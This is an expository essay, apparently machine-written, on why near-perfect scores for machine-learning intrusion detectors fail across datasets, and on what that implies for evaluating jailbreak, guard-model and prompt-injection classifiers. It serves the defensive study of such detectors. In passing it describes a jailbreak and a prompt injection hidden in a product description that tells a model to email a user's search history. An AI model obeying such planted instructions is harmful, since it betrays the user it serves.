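# Cross-dataset failures in machine-learning intrusion detection and what they imply for testing jailbreak and harmful-content classifiers

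## Two kinds of detector and how they are tested

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) is software that examines traffic on a computer network and flags attacks. Researchers have trained these systems on public datasets since the late 1990s. For years they have reported scores above 99%, but many of the detectors with those scores fail on traffic from another network. Companies that run large language models now rely on related software that examines the model's inputs or outputs and flags attempts to get dangerous help. Some of these attempts are jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get help that the model is trained to refuse. Developers of jailbreak classifiers also report near-perfect scores on public test sets. Whether the failures of intrusion detectors are a reason to distrust these scores depends largely on how similar the two kinds of detector are, and on how similar their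 test data are.

### From a network connection to a label

Computers communicate by exchanging packets, small units of data that each carry the addresses of sender and receiver. Many detectors work on flows instead of individual packets, because traffic volumes have grown and encryption now hides much of what packets contain. A flow is the packets of one connection between two machines, summarised as a row of statistics. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025), a survey of 89 public datasets, gives the usual rule for grouping packets into flows. Packets in the same flow must share a source address, a destination address, a port number at each end (which identifies the program sending or receiving) and a transport protocol.

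The most popular tool for turning packets into flows is CICFlowMeter. According to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS*, the web page for one of the datasets discussed below, the program treats the direction of the first packet as forward. It then collects packets until the connection closes or a time limit runs out, and computes more than 80 statistics. Many are calculated separately for each direction, including the number of packets, their total size, the largest and average packet sizes, and the gaps between packets.

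FKIE-CAD, a cyber-defence department of the German research organisation Fraunhofer, reprints a few rows from the CIC-IDS2017 dataset. One row records a connection from the address 172.16.0.1 to port 80, the ordinary web port, of a server at 192.168.10.50. The connection lasted about 5.2 seconds, and each side sent seven packets, totalling 1,022 bytes to the server and 2,321 bytes back. The last of dozens of further columns holds the label, "Web Attack – Brute Force", which means that a program was guessing passwords. A benign row from the same morning records a 0.26-second visit to a different web server, with four packets each way, 207 bytes out and 1,709 back.

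The institute's machine-learning version of the file drops the addresses and the time of day and keeps 78 numbers and a label for each row. A classifier trained on it therefore has no access to what the packets contained. Training finds combinations of these numbers that go with each label, and the trained classifier gives each new row a score.

### Why most intrusion data comes from staged networks

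Labelled traffic from a working network is difficult to obtain. The traffic contains private information, and anonymising it means removing addresses or packet contents that some detectors need. Even experts struggle to decide which connections were attacks, and an attack that nobody noticed will be labelled benign. Goldschmidt and Chudá found that 71% of the datasets contain only emulated normal traffic, produced on a test network by scripts, traffic generators or people following a plan. In only 17% is all the normal traffic real.

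On a test network the researchers know who attacked whom and when, so they can label flows from a timetable. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* lists the password-guessing attack for 9:20 to 10:00 on Thursday 6 July 2017, with the addresses of attacker and victim. (The example row above bears a time of 9:15, so the published timetable is approximate at best.)

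Three staged datasets recur in the experiments on intrusion detection:

- CIC-IDS2017 covers five working days on a small office-like network. Scripts imitated the web, email and file-transfer habits of 25 real users, while other machines carried out attacks such as password guessing, denial of service and port scanning on every day except Monday.
- CSE-CIC-IDS2018 repeats the idea on Amazon's cloud, at a larger scale: 50 attacking machines against an imitation company with 420 machines and 30 servers.
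- UNSW-NB15 comes from the University of New South Wales in Canberra. As UNSW describes it, a commercial traffic generator named IXIA PerfectStorm produced both the normal traffic and nine categories of attack, for about 2.5 million records in all. FKIE-CAD's *UNSW-NB15* adds that the traffic came from two runs totalling 31 hours, with one attack per second in the first run and ten per second in the second.

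UNSW-NB15's makers computed its 49 columns with tools other than CICFlowMeter, so a detector trained on CICFlowMeter columns cannot run on the dataset directly. Someone first has to recompute a common set of columns from the original packets. Goldschmidt and Chudá credit Sarhan and colleagues with doing this for UNSW-NB15, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and two other datasets, which made comparisons across them much easier.

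### From a prompt to a label

Developers have two main ways to classify a prompt. One is a guard model, a separate model that labels prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example from Meta, made by further training a seven-billion-parameter language model. The model's input has four parts: an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the format for the answer. In the paper's illustration, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The correct output is "safe" if the model is told to judge the user, but if it is told to judge the assistant, the correct output is "unsafe", followed on a second line by the code for criminal planning.

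A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so a guard model that answers in words also provides a numeric score, the probability of "unsafe" as the first token. Some newer guard models allow a third answer. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard can call an item "controversial", so the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives two sets of results for the same model on the same test, one for a strict mode that counts such items as unsafe and one for a loose mode that counts them as safe.

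The alternative to a guard model is an activation probe, a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations. Suppose the tiger question goes to a chatbot. As the chatbot's model processes the question, each layer turns each token into a long list of numbers, its activations. A simple probe takes these lists from one layer, averages them over the tokens, multiplies each number in the average by a learned weight and adds everything up:

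score = σ(w · x̄ + b)

Here x̄ is the averaged list, w holds the weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses this probe as a baseline for more elaborate designs that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. Probes are cheap because the chatbot has already computed the activations they need, whereas checking every conversation with a second model of similar ability could double the cost.

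Designs differ in which activations they use. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses only the activations at the last token of the user's message. The probes in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) run while the model writes its reply, and smooth the score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token cannot cause a whole answer to be flagged.

A probe and a flow classifier each take a row of numbers and return a score, and researchers often use the same off-the-shelf methods for both. But an engineer chose and named each of the 78 flow statistics, while a probe reads thousands of activations that nobody named. Fomin notes that a single activation may respond to several unrelated concepts. This makes it harder to find out what a probe has learned from its training data.

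### Four kinds of unwanted text

Papers on prompt classifiers often use "malicious" or "unsafe" for things that have little in common. A harmful request is an undisguised request for prohibited help, such as Fomin's example of a prompt asking how to obtain and use firearms illegally. A jailbreak disguises the request, as in another of Fomin's examples, where the model is asked to imagine two bots, one of which wants to learn how to make a toxin.

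In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, to redirect what it does. The user may be innocent. Fomin gives the example of a user who asks for the details of a laptop in an online shop, where the product description contains an instruction to email the user's search history to a stranger. Toxic content is abusive or hateful language. It can occur separately from dangerous requests, as when someone only insults a chatbot or politely asks it for help with a bomb.

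A detector built for one of these jobs is often scored on another. Fomin, for example, also runs two dedicated prompt-injection detectors on harmful requests. Inan and colleagues test Llama Guard on ToxicChat, about 10,000 items from real conversations with chatbots, labelled according to a definition of toxicity. They also note that Perspective API, an older tool for moderating online comments, focuses on toxicity and has no category for illegal weapons. A poor score in such a test may reflect that the detector was built for a different job, which is a separate problem from failing at its own job on new data.

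### Where the prompts come from

Researchers who study prompt attacks rarely need a test network, since they can write attacks themselves or collect them from others. But many of their datasets contain only one class. Every prompt in AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400 in the version Fomin uses) is malicious, and most are plain requests for harmful help. WildJailbreak supplies disguised requests, and 91% of the 2,210 prompts Fomin takes from it are malicious.

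*JailbreakBench* (2024) is more balanced. It pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 benign ones on the same topics. For example, it pairs a request to plan a fake charity with a request to describe businesses that misused charitable donations. Of the harmful requests, 18% come from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, so a detector trained on AdvBench may be tested on prompts from its own training data.

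To train or test on a wholly malicious collection, researchers need benign text from another source. Fomin's 17 test datasets include six that are entirely malicious and five that are entirely benign. The benign ones include emails from the energy company Enron and Dolly, a set of general questions and instructions. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) compare the malicious items of every dataset with one shared pool of benign prompts. This makes results for different attack datasets easier to compare, but the malicious and benign items still mostly come from different sources.

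### What the scores measure

Suppose a detector examines 100 items, of which 10 are attacks. The share of attacks among all items, here 10%, is the base rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Benign items | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all items that the detector classifies correctly, here 8 attacks and 81 benign items out of 100, or 89%. A detector that never flagged anything would reach 90%, so accuracy alone is a poor guide when attacks are rare. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items that it flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks, here 8 of 17, or 47%. If recall and FPR stay the same, precision falls as the base rate falls, because there are more benign items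 to flag by mistake for each attack.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between predicted and true labels. It runs from -1 to 1, and guessing gives about 0. For the table, it is (8 × 81 − 9 × 2) / √(17 × 83 × 10 × 90), or 0.56, which is less favorable than the accuracy of 89%.

All of these numbers depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector flags an item. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random benign item, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table allows 900 pairings of an attack with a benign item, and if the attack scored higher in 855 of them, the AUC would be 0.95. Even when the AUC is high, a threshold chosen on one dataset may not suit another, because all the scores may move up or down together.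 AUC and FPR cannot be calculated on a dataset with no benign items. Accuracy on such a dataset is the same as recall, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%.

### Tests inside one dataset and across several

In a within-dataset test, researchers train and test a detector on different rows of the same dataset. Inan and colleagues did this when they randomly assigned three quarters of their labelled prompts and replies to training and kept the rest for evaluation. In a cross-dataset test, researchers train on one or more datasets and test on another that was collected separately. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing does this for each dataset in a collection, training on all the others each time. Researchers use cross-dataset tests to include some distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is applied to.

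Random splitting keeps the training rows out of the test, but it does not remove artefacts, which are patterns that come from how a dataset was made rather than from the thing to be detected. FKIE-CAD's rows may contain an example. One column gives a connection's initial window size, roughly the amount of data a machine will accept at the start. The machine's operating system normally sets this value. It is 29,200 bytes in the password-guessing row, where the attacker used Kali Linux, and 8,192 in the benign row described earlier, where the machine ran Windows 10. Two rows cannot show whether this pattern is common in the other three million or so, but if it is, a classifier could do well by telling Linux from Windows. It would then often raise false alarms on a network where the staff used Linux.

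A classifier that relied on the window size in this way would be using a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in its own dataset but not elsewhere. Prompt collections can contain shortcuts too. If every Enron email in the training data is benign, a detector can learn to treat an email's layout as evidence that the text is benign, without learning anything about attacks. The shortcut still works in a within-dataset test because the test emails come from the same archive as the training emails.

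## What a near-perfect test score establishes

When a dataset is split at random, the training and test rows come from the same source. The test score therefore estimates how often the detector would be right on new rows from that source. Statistical theory supports no broader claim, even when the score is close to 100%.

### How precise the estimate is

Suppose a detector classifies 9,980 of 10,000 test rows correctly, an accuracy of 99.8%. If the rows are independent draws from the source, the standard error of this figure is

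√(0.998 × 0.002 / 10,000) ≈ 0.00045,

or about 0.045 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the accuracy on further rows from the same source is probably within 0.09 points of 99.8%. Many intrusion datasets are far larger. With 600,000 test rows, about a fifth of CIC-IDS2017, the margin would be 0.01 points.

The weak assumption here is that the rows are independent. A password-guessing program opens one connection after another and does almost the same thing in each, so its flows can be near-copies. Suppose the 10,000 rows consist of 500 groups of 20 near-copies, and the detector treats all the copies in a group alike. Its 20 errors are then one misclassified group out of 500. The accuracy is still 99.8%, but one error in 500 is compatible with a true error rate from almost zero to 1.1%. Twenty independent errors in 10,000 would narrow that range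 to about 0.1% to 0.3%.

When a random split puts some near-copies in the training data and the rest in the test data, a detector can get test rows right by memorising training rows. The score is then too high as well as less certain. For this reason, D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2023), in *Castles Built on Sand*, removed duplicate rows from 17 security datasets before testing anything on them.

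Prompt collections have the same problem when they include many versions of one attack. To build *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, Shire and Kim (2026) had a language model paraphrase real examples of the scarcer attack types. They kept all versions of one original on the same side of the split. Even so, their best detector had an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.997 on the machine-written items and 0.983 on the rest. They attribute the gap to the uniform style of the machine-written text, which keeping the versions together does not remove.

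### The data a test samples and the data a detector meets

Let P be the distribution that the dataset came from and Q the distribution that the detector meets in use. Each draw from P or Q is a pair (x, y), where x is a flow or a prompt and y is its true label. The error rates of a detector f are

R_P(f) = the probability that f(x) ≠ y when (x, y) comes from P

R_Q(f) = the probability that f(x) ≠ y when (x, y) comes from Q

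*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a random-split test as a kind of contract about average performance on future data from P. In the example above, the 0.2% error is an estimate of R_P(f), and Q does not enter the calculation of the interval. If a third of the traffic on a new network is of kinds that never occur under P, the detector could misclassify all of that third and R_P(f) would still be 0.2%. Applying the score to the new network requires a further argument or test to show that P and Q are alike in the ways that affect the detector.

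It helps to split the error rate by class. If π is the base rate, then

error rate = π × (1 − recall) + (1 − π) × FPR.

Q can differ from P in the inputs within each class, which changes recall and FPR. It can also differ in the base rate, which doesn't change recall or FPR but changes how much each one counts. People can also apply the labels differently, so the same flow or prompt counts as an attack under P but not under Q.

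The normal traffic in CIC-IDS2017 covers only a handful of protocols on one small network. Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2023) point out in *Machine Learning on Public Intrusion Datasets* that traffic on working networks is much more varied and keeps changing, and that most of it may be unlike anything a detector was trained on.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a change on jailbreak detectors. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of 200 benign prompts from Dolly, the collection of general questions and instructions, then ran the detectors on benign prompts from real users in ToxicChat. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 stored examples. It flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on which of four chat models supplied the activations. Two hundred prompts are too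 few to set a threshold exactly, but the researchers calculated that chance alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%. MTK's stored examples include other Dolly prompts, which may explain why it scored Dolly prompts as especially harmless. But detectors that use no Dolly data also exceeded 5%, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

**Base rate.** A single flooding attack can produce a great many flows. Catillo and colleagues count 230,124 rows in CIC-IDS2017 from one denial-of-service tool, roughly 8% of the dataset, whereas a network that is not being flooded has none. Tests of detectors for language models contain even larger shares of attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or abnormal behaviour in agents (language models that can use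 tools such as email or payment services). In the test samples that included both normal and abnormal cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total, and none of the evaluations varied the share.

In a staged dataset, the label "attack" usually means that an attack tool was running, but a network operator is more likely to care whether the attack threatens a service. Catillo and colleagues cite earlier work in which the denial-of-service attacks from CIC-IDS2017 and several other collections had little effect on well-configured web servers. Researchers may therefore report detecting nearly 100% of attacks that would barely disturb a real service. The label "harmful" can be just as loose when applied to text. Tehabsim and colleagues reread 40 model replies that HarmBench's grading had marked as harmful, and only 3 met their stricter standard, which required harm that a reader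 could act on.

The three changes usually occur together. When a company installs a detector trained on staged traffic, the inputs are new, there are far fewer attacks, and the company has its own criteria for what should raise an alarm. A single low score on the company's data would not be enough to tell which of these changes caused it.

### Models with equal scores can behave differently

R_P and R_Q describe one particular trained model. Training involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, so repeating it with a different random seed produces a different model. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that score about equally well on P. These models may behave very differently on Q.

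One of their examples is an epidemic in which each infected person passes the disease to β people a day and remains infectious for D days. While almost everyone is still susceptible, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D. Early case counts determine this rate but not β and D separately. The rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so the two pairs of values fit the early data equally well. But in the standard model of an epidemic, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and less than 5% with the second. More early data of the same kind would hardly help distinguish the two pairs.

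The same thing can happen with flows. In a dataset, either the initial window size or the sizes and timing of the packets might be enough to separate password guessing from benign traffic perfectly. A model that relied on either clue would score 100%, but the one that used window size would raise false alarms wherever ordinary users ran Linux.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The copies that did slightly better on the ordinary test did not reliably do better on altered images, so the test score would not have been a reliable way to choose a seed for them.

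D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which a shortcut improves the score on P. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Because the marks reflected some of the doctors' judgement, a model that ignored them would have done worse on that dataset. Every well-trained model should learn a shortcut that improves the score, whereas a defect that comes only from underspecification should vary with the random seed.

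Both patterns appear in Shire and Kim's results. They trained the same prompt-injection detector with five seeds and got an average F1 of 0.988, with a standard deviation of 0.0008. On 872 benign prompts about security topics from public collections, the five models flagged an average of 33%, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The threshold that gave the best F1 on held-out data ranged from 0.01 to 0.90 across the five models. The seed clearly made some difference, but all five models had far too many false alarms, so most of the problem is a defect they share.

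### When one comparison per feature is enough

A score is also hard to interpret without knowing how well a very crude method would do. D'hooge and colleagues tested an extremely crude one on 14 datasets of network traffic and three of malware. They first removed addresses and other columns already known to give the label away. For each remaining column in a dataset, they searched for the single cut-off that best separated the two classes, such as "call it an attack if the average packet is larger than this". They kept every column that did better than guessing and averaged the yes-or-no answers, weighting each column equally.

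On a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, the averaged answers had an AUC of 0.999 for distributed denial-of-service attacks, 0.998 for password guessing and 0.97 for web attacks. On USB-IDS-1, a 2021 collection of denial-of-service attacks, a single comparison on the initial window size reached 0.999 without averaging. The method did less well on UNSW-NB15 (0.78) and NSL-KDD (0.93), an older dataset whose test portion was designed to include attacks missing from the training portion.

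These results mean that a near-perfect score on the easy datasets shows little about a model. If a deep neural network reaches 99.9% on rows that one cut-off per column can separate, the score is no evidence that the network has learned anything subtle. D'hooge and colleagues also report that training on 1% of the rows of the largest datasets, or even 0.1%, barely lowers the scores. This suggests that the millions of rows repeat a small number of patterns many times.

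A task may be easy for good reasons. Flooding a server requires a great deal of traffic, so a cut-off on traffic volume might work on any network. A cut-off on window size is much more suspicious, since it may only identify an operating system. Checking which columns produce a high score can help distinguish these cases. Pooling data from several sources gives another hint. When D'hooge and colleagues combined the distributed denial-of-service attacks from three datasets, the AUC fell to 0.84. They had also removed further suspect columns from the pooled data, so the drop does not show how much of the original ease was specific to one network.

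The crude method is less informative when it fails than when it succeeds. On two datasets, CTU-13 and CIDDS-001, it did no better than guessing. D'hooge and colleagues conclude that no method could do well on them, because the values of attacks and benign flows overlap almost completely in every column. But a model that combines columns can separate two classes even if they overlap in each column, and the experiment does not show whether that is possible here. For prompts, classifiers that only count words provide a similar baseline.

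### Rare attacks and false alarms

The effect of a change in the base rate is easier to calculate than that of any other change between P and Q. Suppose a detector examines a million items, of which 100 are attacks, and has a recall of 99% and an FPR of 1%. It raises 99 true alarms and 9,999 false alarms (1% of the 999,900 benign items). Its precision is 99 / 10,098, or about 1%, although it classifies 99% of all items correctly.

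| FPR | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 99 | 10 | 91% |

In general,

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR).

When π is tiny, the FPR must be about as small as π for even half of the alarms to be real. Raising recall from 99% to 100% would add one true alarm to the table and barely change the precision.

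Axelsson (2000) applied this argument to intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The fallacy is ignoring how rare something is when judging what a positive test means. Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even with perfect recall, the FPR would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. At that FPR, a more realistic recall of 70% would lower the share to 58%. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would then pay attention to them. Several detectors with results published at the time had FPRs between ten and a thousand times too high.

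Axelsson acknowledges that his numbers were assumptions. The evidence on how many false alarms people tolerate came from power stations and paper mills because nobody had studied it in computer security. The result also depends on what counts as one item. A detector that judges a whole day of activity makes far fewer decisions than one that judges each log record, and a larger share of its items will contain an attack.

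For prompt injection, Shire and Kim calculated how precision would change as attacks became rarer if the detector's recall and FPR stayed the same. Their best detector's precision falls from 0.893 with nine benign prompts per attack to 0.070 with 999. Abbasi and colleagues judge whole agent sessions and consider attack rates of 1% to 10%, far above Axelsson's. At 2%, a detector with an AUC of 0.879 still produces about 12 false alerts for every true one, a precision of 0.076. That precision ranges from 0.039 to 0.117 depending only on how many of the benign sessions resemble attacks.

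The need for a low FPR also makes AUC less useful, because AUC covers every threshold, including those that would flag half of all benign traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues reset MTK's threshold on real users' prompts, aiming for an FPR of 5%, and then tested MTK on jailbreaks that add an adversarial string to the request. With activations from Llama 3, the AUC was 0.918 but the recall was 0.2%. Most attacks scored higher than most benign prompts, but hardly any scored as high as the top few percent of benign prompts.

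When a test set consists mostly of attacks, a detector can score high precision and recall despite a high false-positive rate. Catillo and colleagues construct an example with 10,000 attack rows and 100 normal rows. The detector catches 9,900 of the attacks and wrongly flags 50 of the normal rows. Its precision and recall are both about 0.99, even though it flags half the normal rows. If attacks were 1% of the traffic instead of 99%, its precision would be about 0.02.

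False alarms have different consequences for the two kinds of detector. An intrusion alarm normally goes to an analyst, and low precision wastes the analyst's time. A chatbot's developer may let a guard model block requests without human review. At an FPR of 1%, the guard model then blocks one harmless request in a hundred, whatever its precision.

### Why intrusion detection is a hard case

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning had done so well at product recommendation, spam filtering and character recognition, but so few intrusion detectors built with it were running on real networks. They focused on anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it. Machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training data than at finding something new. Training a detector only on normal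 traffic requires assuming that the examples cover everything normal, which is the "closed world" of the title.

Errors are also unusually harmful in intrusion detection. A shop loses little by recommending the wrong book, while a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and one missed intrusion can do serious damage. False alarms are likely because the volume of normal traffic, the length of connections and the mix of applications can change greatly within hours without any attack. When the system reports something unusual, the operator still has to work out whether it matters, a problem Sommer and Paxson call a semantic gap. The answer depends partly on local policy, since one site may forbid file sharing that another considers routine.

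Sommer and Paxson also cite the shortage of publicly available real traffic for testing, and the fact that attackers, unlike a bookshop's customers, have an incentive to change their behaviour to avoid detection.

Classifiers in studies of CIC-IDS2017 and similar datasets are usually trained on labelled attacks. They avoid part of the first difficulty because they have examples of both classes, but they still face it with new kinds of attack. Prompt classifiers share most of the other difficulties, including varied inputs and adversaries who adapt. The semantic gap is probably narrower for them, because a reviewer can often see at once why a flagged prompt might be dangerous, which is rarely possible with a row of 78 flow statistics.

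### What a high score does establish

A high within-dataset score on reasonably balanced classes shows that the labels can be learned from these inputs. Flow statistics omit packet contents, and it was not obvious beforehand that they would be enough to tell password guessing from ordinary browsing, even on one network. The score does not show whether the model learned something about attacks or relied on a shortcut.

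A near-perfect score is also fair evidence that the code works. If a programming error had attached the labels to the wrong rows, the detector would normally do no better than guessing. But some errors raise the score, especially those that cause leakage, where the training or input data contain information about the test labels that would be absent in use. A result that looks too good is therefore a reason to check the code again.

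Researchers can also use near-perfect scores to compare methods on data from one source, if the difference is large enough. On separate test sets of 10,000 independent rows, the 0.1-point difference between 99.8% and 99.7% has a margin of error of about 0.14 points, so it could easily be chance. Testing both methods on the same rows narrows the margin, but results still vary between random seeds. D'hooge and colleagues complain that many claimed gains for new intrusion detectors are no larger than the differences between repeated runs of one method.

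Even a clear ranking of detectors may hold only for the data source on which they were tested. Abbasi and colleagues compared several detectors of hijacked agents while reducing the share of tool calls made to tools seen in training. When that share fell to about half, the trailing detectors caught up with the leaders, and below that the ranking reversed.

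## Faults in intrusion datasets that give the answer away

Whoever stages an attack dataset decides which machine sends the attacks, when it sends them, what it targets, and how software turns the recorded packets into labelled rows. Each decision can leave artefacts in the attack rows. Researchers have been finding these artefacts in the standard datasets for more than two decades, mostly by examining the packets behind the rows.

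### Two early cases

In 1999 MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran an intrusion-detection evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, on a simulated air force network. Eight organisations entered 18 systems. The top four found 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect, with at most 100 false alarms.

Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, tested the same data with a detector that should have been too simple to work. It records the values that one byte in the first packet of each incoming connection takes in attack-free training traffic, then raises an alarm at any other value. The version that read the third byte of the sender's address detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%), with 43 false alarms.

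Another version checked the time-to-live (TTL), a counter that each router lowers by one so that lost packets eventually expire. It detected 24 attacks with only four false alarms. Seven unrelated attacks had TTL values of 126 or 253, which never occurred in the training traffic. Mahoney and Chan believe that the laboratory generated attacks and background traffic on different physical machines, so attack packets arrived with a TTL one lower than the rest.

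They then mixed the simulated traffic with an equal duration of real traffic from a university server. The address version now found no attacks, and the TTL version found five, with 43 false alarms. The real traffic contained 177 different TTL values and 24,924 client addresses, compared with 9 and 29 in the simulation, so an unfamiliar value was no longer a strong sign of an attack. One server is a small sample of the internet, but any network with similarly varied traffic would hide these clues.

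KDD Cup 99, for years the most widely used intrusion dataset, came from the 1998 round of the same programme. Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues (2009), in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set*, note that its 41 columns do not include the TTL, so that clue did not carry over. They found a different fault in repeated rows, which made up 78% of the 4.9 million rows in the training file, 93% of that file's attack rows and 75% of the separate test file.

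Repeated rows distort a score because a mistake on a common row counts many times and can dominate the result. Tavallaee and colleagues tested a support vector machine that scored only 65% on the original test file because it misclassified one of the most frequent rows. It scored higher when that row counted only once.

The other distortion arises when researchers draw training and test rows from the same file, as many did with KDD. Suppose a row occurs five times and 80% of rows go to training at random. For any copy in the test set, the chance that none of the other four is in the training set is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so the classifier has almost certainly been trained on an identical row.

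But removing the repeated rows would not have made the task hard. Tavallaee and colleagues trained 21 classifiers (seven methods, each on three training samples), and all 21 agreed on the correct label for 98% of the rows in the training file and 87% in the test file. Counting each distinct row once lowers these figures only to 94% and 83%. Their replacement dataset, NSL-KDD, leaves out the repeats and favours rows that some of the classifiers got wrong.

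### How one connection became two rows

The makers of CIC-IDS2017 designed it to meet a published list of quality criteria for intrusion datasets, and many researchers accepted it without checking. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) examines its packets and the source code of CICFlowMeter, the program that converted those packets into rows.

The most widespread fault is in how CICFlowMeter handled the end of a connection. Under TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, each machine marks a packet with a FIN flag when it has finished sending, and the connection closes only when both have done so. CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first FIN, so the leftover packets, usually an acknowledgement and the other side's FIN, became a separate flow. These leftover flows make up 25.9% of the dataset. When Engelen and colleagues rejoined them to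 their connections, the number of flows from password guessing against a file server fell from 7,934 to 3,984.

A leftover flow inherited the label of its connection, even though closing a connection looks much the same whether or not it carried an attack. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, still learned to tell attack leftovers from benign ones. It relied mainly on four columns, including header length and initial window size, whose values reflected the particular attack tools and were unrelated to what the attacks did. For some attacks, the classifier recognised the leftovers more reliably than the flows that carried the attack, so its scores fell slightly when Engelen and colleagues corrected this fault.

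### Labels from a timetable

CIC-IDS2017's makers labelled a flow as an attack whenever it ran between the attacker's and the victim's addresses at the scheduled time, even if the attacker sent no data in it.

A botnet is a group of infected machines that take orders from a controller. In this dataset, the controller rejected about two of every three connections from the infected machines. Engelen and colleagues created an "attempted" category for flows in which the side that opened the connection sent no data. They exempted port scans, which do not need to send any. The change cut the botnet flows from 2,208 to 738 and the cross-site scripting flows from 679 to 27. Cross-site scripting is an attack that plants malicious code in a web page.

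They trained a random forest on three quarters of the rows and tested it on the rest, first with the original data and then after each correction. "Attempted" flows counted as benign. The table gives overall accuracy and the F1 for individual attacks:

| | Original | Connections rejoined | Empty attacks relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all classes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| F1, botnet | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
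| F1, web password guessing | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| F1, cross-site scripting | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| F1, port scan | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Overall accuracy barely registers the change because the original data had only 1,956 botnet flows among 2.8 million. A classifier that missed all of them would lose 0.07 percentage points. (The cross-site scripting scores are unreliable for a related reason, since a quarter of 27 flows is about seven.)

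With the original labels, the classifier learned to treat reset packets as a sign of a botnet. A machine sends a reset to refuse or abort a connection, so the classifier was recognising failed connections. On another network, it might flag an ordinary program that tried a closed port.

Relabelling changed the test rows as well as the training rows and made the task easier, so the rise from 0.60 to 0.99 does not mean that the classifier found more botnets. Engelen and colleagues also report that the absence of resets became an important sign of a botnet in the corrected data. Most successful connections have no resets either, so this sign may work mainly because the rejected attempts are now labelled benign.

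Whether an empty connection is mislabelled depends partly on what the detector is for. Some of the relabelled flows are requests that failed because a denial-of-service attack had already brought the server down, and an operator might reasonably want to know about them. But Engelen and colleagues argue that a detector that examines each flow separately cannot tell such a request from any other failed connection.

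DoS Hulk, the largest attack category in CIC-IDS2017, did not work as intended. The attack should tie up a web server by holding connections open, but the version used asked the server to close each one. A classifier that detects DoS Hulk perfectly in this dataset has learned to detect a faulty version of the attack.

In a later audit, *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022), Liu, Engelen and colleagues report errors in the attacks, calculated columns, documentation and labels of both CIC-IDS2017 and its successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They reconstructed the labelling rules and released corrected data. In the instructions for the accompanying software, *CNS2022 Code*, they tell users to delete one capture file from the 2018 dataset because it contains the previous day's traffic and produces duplicate flows.

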